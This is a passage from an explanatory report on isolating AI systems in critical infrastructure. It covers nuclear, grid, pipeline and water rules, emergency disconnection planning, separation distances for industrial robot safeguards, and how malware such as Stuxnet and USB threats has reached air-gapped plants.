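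One of these tools is Atomic Canyon's NIVA, which became available to the whole fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA searches regulations, technical reports and operating experience from across the industry. Neutron connects to one station's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, so a plant worried about leaks has more reason to isolate it. But a question typed into a shared service such as NIVA can also reveal that a plant has a problem. A troubleshooting assistant now in development would bring AI closer to operations than document search does, even if a person still carried out every repair.

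### Electricity, pipelines and water

Outside nuclear power, the binding rules tend to require controlled connections.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, CIP-005, requires companies to put their more important networked control systems inside an electronic perimeter. Traffic may cross only at access points the company has identified. The company must have a reason for each kind of traffic it permits and block everything else. Anyone logging in from outside must go through an intermediate computer, using encryption and more than one proof of identity. The standard does not require an air gap, and a well-configured firewall can meet much of it.

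Whether the CIP standards cover an AI system depends partly on how quickly it could cause harm. They focus on equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that adjusts voltages minute by minute could meet that test. A model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead probably would not, but many of the same requirements apply if its server is inside the electronic perimeter. NERC wrote the standards around devices that a company controls, which makes it difficult to move a covered system to a public cloud. The standards can therefore lead a company to keep an AI system on its own premises even when they don't require it to isolate the system.

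Pipeline rules in the US grew out of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the country's largest pipeline for refined fuel. The attackers breached the company's office systems, and the company shut down the pipeline in response. The resulting fuel shortages on the East Coast lasted a week, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then began issuing security directives for the most critical pipelines. Operators of these pipelines must divide their networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if an attacker compromises the office systems, and vice versa.

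The TSA's directives do not prescribe an air gap, but their goal is close to isolation in the Australian agency's sense, because the pipeline has to be able to run without the office network. If a company's pumps depended on a delivery schedule from an AI system on that network, an attack there could stop fuel deliveries again, so the company would need another way to schedule them.

Water utilities have the lightest duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including automated ones, and prepare an emergency plan, but it does not require them to separate their networks. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after a legal challenge from several states and water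 associations.

Separation in the water sector therefore depends mostly on advice. *CISA Launches CI Fortify*, from the sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, encourages utilities to plan for offline operation and reduce the exposure of their control systems. If the utility with the AI pump adviser ignored this advice, it would not in itself be breaking a federal rule on network separation, but its decision looks harder to justify after the July 2026 attacks on US water systems.

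### AI models for disconnected sites

An operator that keeps its AI system offline needs the model weights on its own equipment, so it cannot use models that developers offer only as an online service.

The simplest option is a model whose developer has published the weights. World Nuclear News reports that the FERMI models behind Neutron are open source on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Another plant could download them once, test them, and carry them to an isolated server. Lauderdale told Utility Dive in 2024 that Atomic Canyon built these specialised models after general language models had struggled with nuclear vocabulary. General models have improved much since then, so a plant choosing a model now should test current ones on its own documents.

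Large technology companies also sell versions of their closed models and cloud software for disconnected sites. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on servers that the customer keeps in its own building. The air-gapped version runs without a connection to Google or the internet. Microsoft sells a similar platform, Azure Local, which has a disconnected mode where local software handles management tasks that Microsoft's online service normally performs.

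These products show that large models can run offline, but not that power stations and waterworks have adopted them. When Google released the air-gapped version of Gemini for general use in August 2025, the customers it named were mainly Singaporean government agencies and telecoms or technology companies. Diablo Canyon is stronger evidence of industrial use, because the operator, journalists and a safety committee have all described the system in place there.

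An operator should also check whether the model will restart without a network connection. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, from the US law firm Crowell, advises operators to look for recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers. Before buying, the operator can test for a hidden licence check by disconnecting the server that runs the model and switching it off and on again.

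### Disconnecting in an emergency

Many operators normally need outside connections but may have to cut them during an attack or a war. Ukrainian engineers isolated substations by hand, without a rehearsed plan, during Russian attacks on the grid in 2015 and 2016, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. The July 2026 advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is meant to help operators prepare to isolate their systems.

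The advice has six steps. For example, an electricity transmission company might use an AI system to forecast how much power each line can carry. Wind and cold air cool the wires, so on many days a line can safely carry more than its fixed rating, the cautious limit engineers use when they lack better information.

1. **Identify the vital systems.** These are the minimum set of systems and networks that the company needs to deliver its critical service. The control room's main computers belong on the list, but billing does not. The company has to decide whether the AI system does.
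2. **Identify the critical customers.** These include military sites and essential services such as hospitals. The company sets a target for what it must deliver to them, for example a certain number of megawatts at a certain quality.
3. **Group systems by importance and trust.** Systems in one group should matter about equally and face similar threats, so that the company can protect them in the same way.
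4. **Map every connection.** The map should include office systems, vendors' remote access, cloud services, other utilities, and any radio, mobile or satellite links. For each connection, the company records who owns it, what data it carries, how long the company can do without it, and how much data it can afford to lose.
5. **Build the separation and isolation points.** The company gives the vital systems their own equipment and local services, and creates places where staff can disconnect them. The agencies accept that this takes time and money, and treat each improvement as worthwhile.
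6. **Write and test an isolation plan.** The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage of disconnection. It also keeps a secure copy on paper, because staff may need the plan when they cannot reach the document server.

Step 2 helps answer the question in step 1. Suppose the AI system lets the company carry 10% more power over a line. If hospitals and other critical customers would still receive enough power at the line's fixed rating, the system is useful but not vital. The company should then keep it outside the isolated network, even if its server stands in the control centre, because the advice allows no connection or shared infrastructure between vital and non-vital systems. If the company cannot meet its target without the extra capacity, it has to treat the system as vital and make sure the system can work alone.

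The table applies the five stages from the agencies' example of a fictional electricity company to two versions of the line-rating system. The cloud version receives readings through the office network and sends forecasts back the same way. The on-site version counts as vital and runs inside the control network.

| Stage | What the company cuts | AI service in the cloud | AI service on site |
|---|---|---|---|
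| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control network | Forecasts continue, but engineers cannot log in from home to repair the equipment that sends the readings | Forecasts continue, but the vendor cannot fix faults remotely |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Forecasts continue, but office staff can no longer log in to enter them in the control system | Forecasts continue, but engineers must use a terminal inside the control network |
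| 3 | All links between the control network and the company's other networks | Stops, because it receives no new readings and cannot deliver forecasts | Continues with the company's own sensors, but loses online weather forecasts and office records |
| 4 | Less important links to other utilities' control networks | Remains unavailable | Loses some neighbours' readings, so forecasts near the edge of the network may get worse |
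| 5 | All remaining outside links to the vital systems | Remains unavailable | Sees only the company's own network; new models and patches arrive on removable media |

The cloud service works almost normally through the first two stages and then fails completely at stage 3. Control-room staff need to be ready to return to the fixed ratings before then. If the link drops while an old forecast is still on the screen, they could load a line for windy weather after the wind has died down. A simple safeguard would be to give every forecast an expiry time, after which the screen shows the fixed rating.

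A cloud service might also have its own mobile connection to equipment in the substations. It would keep working at stage 3 if the company had only unplugged the office network. Staff might be pleased that the forecasts continued, but the service would be using a connection they had meant to cut. Step 4 is supposed to find such links before an emergency.

If an outward data diode stayed in service, the cloud service could keep receiving readings and calculating forecasts. Someone would still have to bring those forecasts into the control room, perhaps by telephone. This might be manageable for a handful of important lines, but not for hundreds whose ratings change every few minutes.

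The on-site service keeps working through all five stages only if the company has prepared it. The obvious weakness is its weather data. If the company had its own weather stations along the lines, it could still estimate how much each line can carry now, but its next-day forecasts would be less reliable. Without any local weather data, the AI system adds little to the fixed ratings, so the company has little reason to keep it running.

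CISA tells operators to assume that, in a conflict, attackers "will have some access to the OT network", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Disconnecting a site might therefore trap an attacker's software inside with the AI system, a risk that the table does not show. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely while isolated. They should keep tested backups offline and spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly. The backup of the on-site AI system should also include test cases, so staff can confirm that the rebuilt system gives the expected answers.

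### How long, and for whom

The Australian target is three months of isolation, but CISA's US version of CI Fortify uses "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the Australian agency, confirmed to iTnews that the advice means full air-gapping during isolation, but called it "probably the last measure of resilience". She said a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but would need a proper plan for three months. The same reasoning applies to AI. Control-room staff could work with old forecasts and overtime for a week, but for three months the company would need either an AI system that runs in isolation or enough trained people to do the job without one.

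The target is not legally binding, and the agency has no enforcement powers. Hutchison said Australia's Department of Home Affairs would decide whether to make any of the target mandatory. She also acknowledged that operators would probably have to pay for changes to their systems. The agency hopes they will include these changes in investment plans already under way.

The joint advice recognises other obstacles to complete isolation besides scattered sites. Some operators need the internet to deliver their critical service. For others, cutting a connection may create a danger, for example if people elsewhere rely on it to receive alarms.

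Such operators should harden the connections they keep, consider a cross-domain solution, and be able to rebuild their vital systems quickly. Those that depend on a carrier's network should also consider an emergency plan to keep critical services connected if that network fails.

Suppose one central AI system recommends start and stop levels for all the pumping stations at the water utility with forty small stations. Isolating each station separately would block those recommendations, even if the AI server were on the utility's own premises. The utility could instead keep the encrypted links between the stations and the server while cutting all other connections. To keep the pumps running if the carrier's lines also failed, each PLC would need safe levels stored locally.

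CISA describes physical isolation as the "most risk-effective solution" and the alternatives as temporary measures. That is reasonable for a power station with a single control room. But a water utility with forty scattered pumping stations may use encrypted links permanently, because private cables to every site could cost more than the utility would gain from them.

### Laws on AI in critical infrastructure

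The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents. An AI system that only schedules pumps to run when electricity is cheap is less likely to qualify, unless its failure could endanger people or property. A document search tool like Neutron would probably not qualify.

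Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. Their security measures must address AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data. The Act doesn't require suppliers or operators to isolate a system from other networks. An operator could use isolation as a security measure, but a well-protected connected system could also comply.

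The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The postponement would not add a duty to isolate AI systems.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system to control all or part of a critical facility to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognised guidance, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks. The law doesn't require an air gap, so a Montana utility could let an AI system run its pumps over an internet connection and still satisfy this provision, as long as its policy dealt reasonably with the risks.

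## How are AI-driven industrial robots isolated?

Factories isolate an AI-driven robot in two ways. Fences, gates and sensors keep people away from the moving machine, while network separation keeps outsiders away from the computers that control it. Neither can replace the other, because an air-gapped robot can still crush a worker who walks up to it, and a fence doesn't stop a network intruder from copying the robot's camera images.

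*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts an accident on 25 January 1979 at a Ford factory in Michigan, where robots fetched parts from shelves. The automated inventory system had a fault, so a worker, Robert Williams, climbed in to fetch parts himself, and a robot struck and killed him. An air gap would not have prevented the accident, because no outside attacker was involved.

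In one modern example, a robot arm in a machine shop lifts metal castings out of a bin and loads them into a lathe. The castings lie in a heap, so their grip points can't be programmed in advance. An AI model uses a camera image to plan a new movement each time.

### Keeping people away from the motion

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the robot cell, which includes the robot's tools, workpieces and safeguards. ISO (2025) revised Part 2 to include the rules for people and robots that share a space. The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because a company can only show that a whole application is safe to work beside, not the robot alone. For example, the same arm might carry a box of tissues in one factory and a hot metal bolt in another.

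The simplest safeguard is a fence. It keeps people out and, if it is strong enough, also stops a casting that slips from the gripper at speed. Workers need to get in to clear jams, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that triggers a stop when the gate opens. Some gates also stay locked until the robot is still, which helps if a person could otherwise reach it before it finished stopping.

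The interlock sends its signal to a safety controller, which may be a separate computer or a specially engineered part of the robot's own controller. The safety controller runs simple, tested logic and can stop the robot whatever the AI model commands. Its role is much the same as that of the safety system in a chemical plant.

Where workers need frequent access, a light curtain can replace part of the fence. It sends beams of light across an opening and triggers a stop when something blocks them. *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, by the sensor manufacturer Leuze, explains that the only way in should be through the beams, so barriers may have to close off the space above and below them. If a worker could stand undetected between the curtain and the robot, the cell also needs a restart interlock, which keeps the robot stopped until somebody deliberately resets it, normally from a place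 where they can see that the cell is empty.

ISO 10218 distinguishes several kinds of stop. A safeguard such as the light curtain triggers a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. In a monitored standstill, the motors can stay powered while a worker is nearby, but the safety controller cuts the power if the arm moves. A monitored standstill would suit a job like refilling the bin every few minutes, because the robot can resume quickly.

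Some applications let people and robots share the space while the robot is working. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three types:

- **Hand-guided control:** a worker steers the arm directly.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops to keep a safe distance.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch a person, but only gently enough to avoid injury. The limits distinguish between a hand that is trapped and an arm that the robot merely pushes aside.

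Power and force limiting would be a poor choice for a robot that swings heavy castings with sharp edges. Speed and separation monitoring could work if the sensors and stopping function are reliable enough.

### How far away the light curtain must be

A light curtain protects nobody if a worker can walk through it and reach the robot before the robot stops. In ISO 13855, ISO (2024) therefore defines a separation distance, the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard. The 2010 edition used this formula:

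S = (K × T) + C

S is the separation distance, and K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the time from the moment the sensor detects the person until the danger has ended. C allows for how far part of the body can reach past the safeguard before the sensor reacts. If the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop and an outstretched arm could pass through undetected, the calculation is:

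S = (1,600 mm/s × 0.5 s) + 850 mm = 800 mm + 850 mm = 1,650 mm

The light curtain must therefore be at least 1.65 metres from the nearest point that the robot or its load can reach.

The current edition splits the allowance in two. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance, still 850 mm in this example. Z covers other sources of error, such as uncertainty about a person's position. If Z is zero, the answer is still 1,650 mm.

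For camera systems, Z is not zero. In its example of a camera mounted above a robot, *3D detection zone* (2026), published by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), allows 50 mm for position error and adds the size of the smallest object that the camera reliably detects. The table applies the same method to the casting robot, with a stopping time of 0.5 seconds.

| Smallest object reliably detected | Part of the body that may get through | Reaching distance | Z | Separation distance |
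|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | Forearm and hand | 388 mm | 105 mm | 1,293 mm |
| 70 mm | Whole arm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,770 mm |
| 200 mm | Whole arm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,900 mm |

Improving the camera's detection capability from 70 mm to 55 mm saves almost half a metre of floor space, because the camera then detects the arm by the time the elbow enters the zone. Space also matters for safety, because a zone that juts into a natural walking route gives workers a reason to bypass it. In virtual-reality tests that DGUV describes, some people kept well clear of the detection zone, but others accepted triggering it if this reduced their productivity only slightly.

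Anyone who builds a cell today has to deal with both editions of ISO 13855. The 2025 robot standard still cites the 2010 edition, and under ISO's rules a dated reference means that only that edition applies. A cautious builder would calculate the distance under each edition and use the larger one.

The formula also assumes that people walk, and the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. If a worker ran towards the robot at 3,000 mm/s, the same calculation without Z would require a distance of 2,350 mm, so a curtain at 1,650 mm would be too close.

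### Why the AI model must not control the safety settings

The 1,650 mm result holds only if the robot stops within 0.5 seconds. According to Pilz, this time consists of the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time, and a tolerance. Every extra tenth of a second adds 160 mm to the distance.

Suppose the AI model loads the lathe faster by swinging the arm at a higher speed, which raises the stopping time to 0.8 seconds. The light curtain should now be 2,130 mm from the danger zone. If it is still at 1,650 mm, a worker's hand could be 480 mm inside the danger zone before the robot stops. The curtain would still appear to work because it would trigger a stop every time.

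Load and reach matter as well as speed. A heavier casting can take longer to stop, and an arm that reaches further than the engineers expected brings the hazard closer to the light curtain.

A conventional robot repeats the same movements, so engineers can measure how long it takes to stop from the worst point in its cycle. Pilz recommends taking ten measurements and using the highest. If an AI model plans new movements, ten ordinary cycles may not include the worst case. Engineers should test the robot at the greatest speed, load and reach they intend to allow, and have the safety controller enforce those limits.

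The AI model must not be able to change those limits, switch off the light curtain or reset the robot after a stop. One way is to let the model send movement requests to the robot's ordinary controller while the curtain, gate and brakes connect to the safety controller. An engineer would need to be at the cell to change the safety settings.

The same arrangement limits what an intruder can do. An intruder who took over the AI model might ruin castings or drive the arm into the lathe, but the robot would still stop when somebody opened the gate. If they could also reach the safety settings, they could raise the speed limit and make the light curtain useless without touching it. Network separation therefore helps protect the physical safeguards, but only if it covers the computers that engineers use to configure them.

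Newer AI models can detect people themselves. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its reasoning model for robots stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. This is a useful addition to the light curtain but cannot replace it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that a similar feature in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 models "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Automatic restarting is a particular concern, because the model might fail to detect a worker behind the lathe and restart the robot.

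### Models that run on the robot

A robot's AI model can run on the robot itself, on a server in the factory or in a remote data centre. Where it runs determines whether the company can isolate the AI from outside networks.

Running the AI on a remote server makes the robot depend on the connection. A gripper that moves at one metre a second travels 20 centimetres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the connection fails, the robot needs to stop safely without instructions from the server. The robot may also have to send camera images out of the factory, which could reveal the company's products and methods.

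Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot and needs no data network. It takes in images and a written instruction and produces movements. The second version, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), also takes in numerical readings of the robot's own position. Only selected testers can use it so far.

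The new version learns much faster than the first. In tests on two types of robot new to the model, it reached success rates of 75.6% and 53.3% with the most training data, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for the first version. A robot that fails one task in four would still need a lot of help in the machine shop, though success rates there could be quite different. Each failure might bring a worker through the gate to free a casting, so physical safeguards matter more when the model is unreliable.

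*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples are enough to adapt the model to a new two-armed robot. If a company trains the model elsewhere, staff will still have to carry the adapted version into an isolated cell and test it there.

Running the model locally can also mean giving up useful online services. Google DeepMind recommends several layers of protection around its on-device model, including a reasoning model that checks whether an action makes sense, conventional controllers that avoid collisions and limit force, and safety functions built for the particular hardware. The reasoning model might, for example, reject an instruction to put a hot casting in a plastic crate. But Google offers its latest reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through its online platforms, so isolating the robot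 would remove this layer unless the company using the robot can run a suitable reasoning model on site. The safety controller matters more for preventing injuries, and it needs no internet connection.

### What security researchers have found

A robot that can work offline may still have a connection for maintenance, software updates or fleet management. For years, researchers have been finding robots exposed to the internet.

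DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, searched the whole IPv4 internet for the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that many researchers use to build robots. They found systems whose sensors and motors anyone could access. With the owners' permission, they viewed images from a robot at a US university and moved it remotely.

*Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018) describes further scans for ROS systems and for the industrial routers that can connect robots to the internet. One machine found was an industrial robot that sorted rubbish. Both studies are old, and ROS was mainly a research platform, so they give little idea of how many factory robots are exposed today. They show, however, that some owners had connected robots to the public internet without effective access controls.

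*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes how researchers took apart a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot already on sale, and studied its software, encryption and network traffic. The robot had some sophisticated protections, including two layers of encryption, but also critical vulnerabilities. The study warns that such a robot could secretly send out data or give an attacker a base for compromising other systems.

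If a humanoid robot shares a network with a factory's lathes, an intruder might reach the lathes through it, even if the safety controller prevents the robot itself from hurting anyone. This could be more serious than losing control of the robot. The humanoid should therefore have its own network, with only the connections it needs for its work.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements to both parts. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety*, Part 1 covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". A manufacturer could protect the safety functions well and still leave camera images or model weights easy to steal, so the machine shop would have to set its own requirements for protecting them.

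### Robots that leave the fence

A mobile robot weakens both physical and network isolation. It carries the hazard around the factory, and because it cannot trail a network cable, it usually needs a radio link for anything it does not do on board.

The distance calculation also has to include the robot's own movement. ISO 13855 now adds a term for how far a mobile hazard travels before it stops. Suppose a wheeled robot is moving at 1,000 mm/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. It covers 100 mm before braking and 200 mm while braking. With the same 850 mm allowance for reach, and leaving out Z, the distance is:

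S = 800 mm + 850 mm + 300 mm = 1,950 mm

At twice the speed with the same brakes, the robot takes 0.9 seconds to stop and travels 1,000 mm. A person can walk 1,440 mm in that time, so the required separation distance rises to 3,290 mm. An AI model that could set the top speed could make the robot's safety sensors inadequate within seconds.

Humanoids and other legged robots are also harder to stop safely, because they have to balance. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes can hold it in place, but a legged robot may fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To stop safely, it may have to take another step or lower itself to the floor, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software.

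This makes it harder to keep the AI model away from the safety functions. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a version of Gemini Robotics 2 that can control an entire humanoid robot. If a model like this also keeps the robot upright, the safety controller cannot simply disconnect the model, so the robot needs a separate balance controller that can take over and bring it to a stable position. Google DeepMind's safety evaluation of the smaller on-device model does not cover the risks of mobile robots or whole-body control.

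An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, considers how the effects of an attack depend on the robot's balance and the phase of its stride. The survey rated 67 of its 130 sources as directly or strongly relevant to four-legged robots, and found that earlier surveys had given these robots little attention. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) found that most of 121 studies of humanoids dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed cybersecurity or standards.

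Factories can find it hard to keep track of radio links. A robot might use the factory's Wi-Fi for its work, Bluetooth for setup and a mobile data connection for the manufacturer's support staff. Outsiders who find an exposed mobile link may not know which owner to warn. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) notes that the registration data for industrial equipment on mobile networks often identifies the telephone company, not the owner.

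A factory can reduce these risks by putting its robots on a private wireless network with no outside connection and physically removing any radios it doesn't need. *Death by AI* (Falco, 2020) argues that separating autonomous machines from the internet makes attacks harder but is not foolproof. If the emergency stop also works by radio, the robot should stop when it loses the signal, because otherwise someone could disable the emergency stop by jamming the signal.

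### Standards for mobile and humanoid robots

In a proposal for new work, BSI, the British standards body, described a gap in the existing standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks from robots moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that need active control to balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. Companies were already using balancing robots at the time.

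ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. It will not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control, so a remotely driven robot dog could fall outside it. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group.

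| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and robot cells, but not mobility | Current editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft by June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-2 | Putting balancing robots to work in a particular workplace | Planned separately |

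ISO is also preparing a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that don't need active balancing.

Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation testing. The perception standard is voluntary and is meant to make robots easier to compare. None of the six is mainly about safeguarding or network security, although some may include relevant requirements.

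A broader plan would address safety more directly. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, including standards for safety governance. China also wants to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units, so many robots could be in use before all the standards are ready.

*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) predicts that humanoids will begin working outside safety cages within 18 months and says that the standards are nowhere near ready. ISO's standard for balancing robots would arrive around mid-2028 if the working group keeps to its timeline, a few months after that 18-month period ends. Until then, a factory could use a humanoid inside a fenced area, where the robot can fall without hitting anyone and an interlocked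 gate stops the robot before a worker comes within reach.

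## What still gets into an isolated plant?

Intruders and malware reach supposedly isolated plants mainly through connections that the owner forgot or never knew about, or on items that staff carry in. An AI system adds to the second problem because staff have to bring in its model, later versions of it, and often a regular supply of records.

### How many plants are really disconnected?

In May 2011, Sean McGurk, who directed a national cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a congressional subcommittee about hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies. "In no case", he said, had the assessors found the operations network separated from the office network. They saw 11 direct connections on average and up to 250 in extreme cases, according to *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale*. (SCADA systems supervise industrial equipment, often over long distances.)

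The testimony showed that an owner's word was not enough to establish that a plant was isolated. It is weaker evidence about plants today, because it is 15 years old and the companies that had assessments may not have been typical. McGurk was also counting links to the office network, many of which may have passed through a firewall, so a plant with 11 links was not necessarily open to the internet.

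Internet scans are much more recent. Researchers send a short query in an industrial protocol to a very large number of addresses and count the devices that answer. Censys observes roughly 134,000 exposed industrial hosts worldwide, about 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' cybersecurity, monitored 15 industrial protocols and detected an average of around 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). A projected rise to 200,000 did not happen. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* tracked four products that Iranian attackers had targeted or shown interest in, and found that exposure fell for all four between June 2025 and March 2026, by 2.8% for one and 30.9% for another. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, Bitsight researcher Umbelino (2026) doubts that years of warnings have had their full effect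 yet.

Counts of exposed devices vary widely between scanning services. The SANS Internet Storm Center found that Censys detected 54,770 devices using the Modbus protocol, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver about 6,300. Some of the devices that respond to scans are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Security Affairs' *Internet-Exposed ICS Devices Raise Alarm for Critical Sectors* describes a much smaller Modbus scan in which 311 devices responded. Researchers discarded 132 of these (42%) as honeypots or unreliable data, leaving 179.

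A scan of the public internet also can't detect a cable between a PLC and an office computer, or show whether the owner of an exposed device ever claimed it was isolated. The scans do show that a lot of industrial equipment has no air gap at all, which is a different finding from McGurk's.

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) covers Windows computers that run the company's antivirus software in industrial networks, including historians, operators' screens and engineers' workstations. Between April and June 2026, the software blocked threats from the internet on 7.61% of them. Those computers could reach outside services at the time, so at least that share was not isolated. The true share is probably higher, because a computer can be online for three months without encountering a threat.

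The training organisation SANS surveyed more than 330 people for its *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), and 21.5% reported an incident. Half of the incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, often through a contractor's remote maintenance link, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. Only about 70 respondents reported an incident, so "half" may mean 35 or so. Only 12.6% of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems, so the rest may have had incidents they never noticed.

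The SANS Institute found that regulated sites had incidents about as often as other sites, but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. This could mean that mandatory separation limits the damage, although regulated companies may also be larger and better staffed.

In another SANS survey, reported in CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat*, 58% of breaches involved a compromise of office IT, 33% involved devices reachable from the internet, and 27% involved "transient devices" such as contractors' laptops and USB drives. These add up to more than 100%, so some breaches involved more than one route. Removing every network link would still have left transient devices as a way in.

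### Breaches of isolated systems

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of malware getting into an isolated plant. Iran kept the controls of its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz off the internet, but Stuxnet still reached them, most probably on removable media. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges.

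Most later cases have involved spying. In 2021, the security company ESET compared 17 families of malware built to reach air-gapped networks and found that all were spying tools that relied on USB drives. In 2024, ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had used USB drives to steal files from isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus and later at a European government organisation.

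Malware that sabotages a machine has to cross the air gap once, but stealing files takes at least two crossings, one to get in and one to carry the files out. A plant that checks drives only on the way in therefore misses its second chance to stop a theft. This matters for an AI system because the model and its training records can be worth stealing.

The recorded cases are probably a poor guide to how often isolated systems are breached. An air-gapped computer cannot send alerts to an outside security company, so an infection can go unnoticed for years. The attackers in the known cases also appear to have had the money and patience of governments, and attempts with less funding may have failed without leaving a trace.

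Attackers can also use a route that investigators haven't seen before. In December 2025, an attack on a Polish power station that heats the homes of about 50,000 people shut down a steam turbine. The analysis took more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that, as far as the national response team knew, nobody had seen the method in an earlier incident. A plant that checks only for known routes would have missed it.

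### Malware on removable media

The newest figures on removable media come from Kaspersky ICS CERT. Honeywell, which makes industrial equipment and sells stations for scanning USB drives, has also published figures, which appear in Help Net Security's *Ransomware and USB attacks are hammering OT systems* and Honeywell's *Cybersecurity in 2024* (2024). The figures are easy to misread because they measure such different things.

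| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24% of computers (Kaspersky ICS CERT) | Industrial computers on which the software blocked a threat from removable media, April to June 2026 | Computers that share no data with Kaspersky, probably including most air-gapped ones |
| One in four incidents (Help Net Security) | Cases in which Honeywell's response team found that somebody had plugged in a USB device | All the drives that caused no trouble |
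| Nearly 5,000 threats in over 31 million files (Help Net Security) | Files that Honeywell's scanning system checked | Threats it did not recognise, and the number of drives |
| 51% of malware (Honeywell) | Malware designed for USB devices in 2024, compared with 9% in the 2019 report | Whether any of it reached a plant or did harm |

Removable media may be the main route left into a computer with no internet or email, although Kaspersky's figure for it is only 0.24%, compared with 7.61% for internet threats. The removable media rate is falling, and June 2026 had the lowest monthly figure in three years.

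Most of the worms and viruses that Kaspersky finds on removable media are either variants of malware from around 2010 or programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Nobody aimed them at a particular plant, but they can still crash old software or use up a computer's processing power. An AI server's expensive processors would be especially useful for mining. Old malware also survives longer in an isolated plant if staff install patches late.

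### A gap that opens on a schedule

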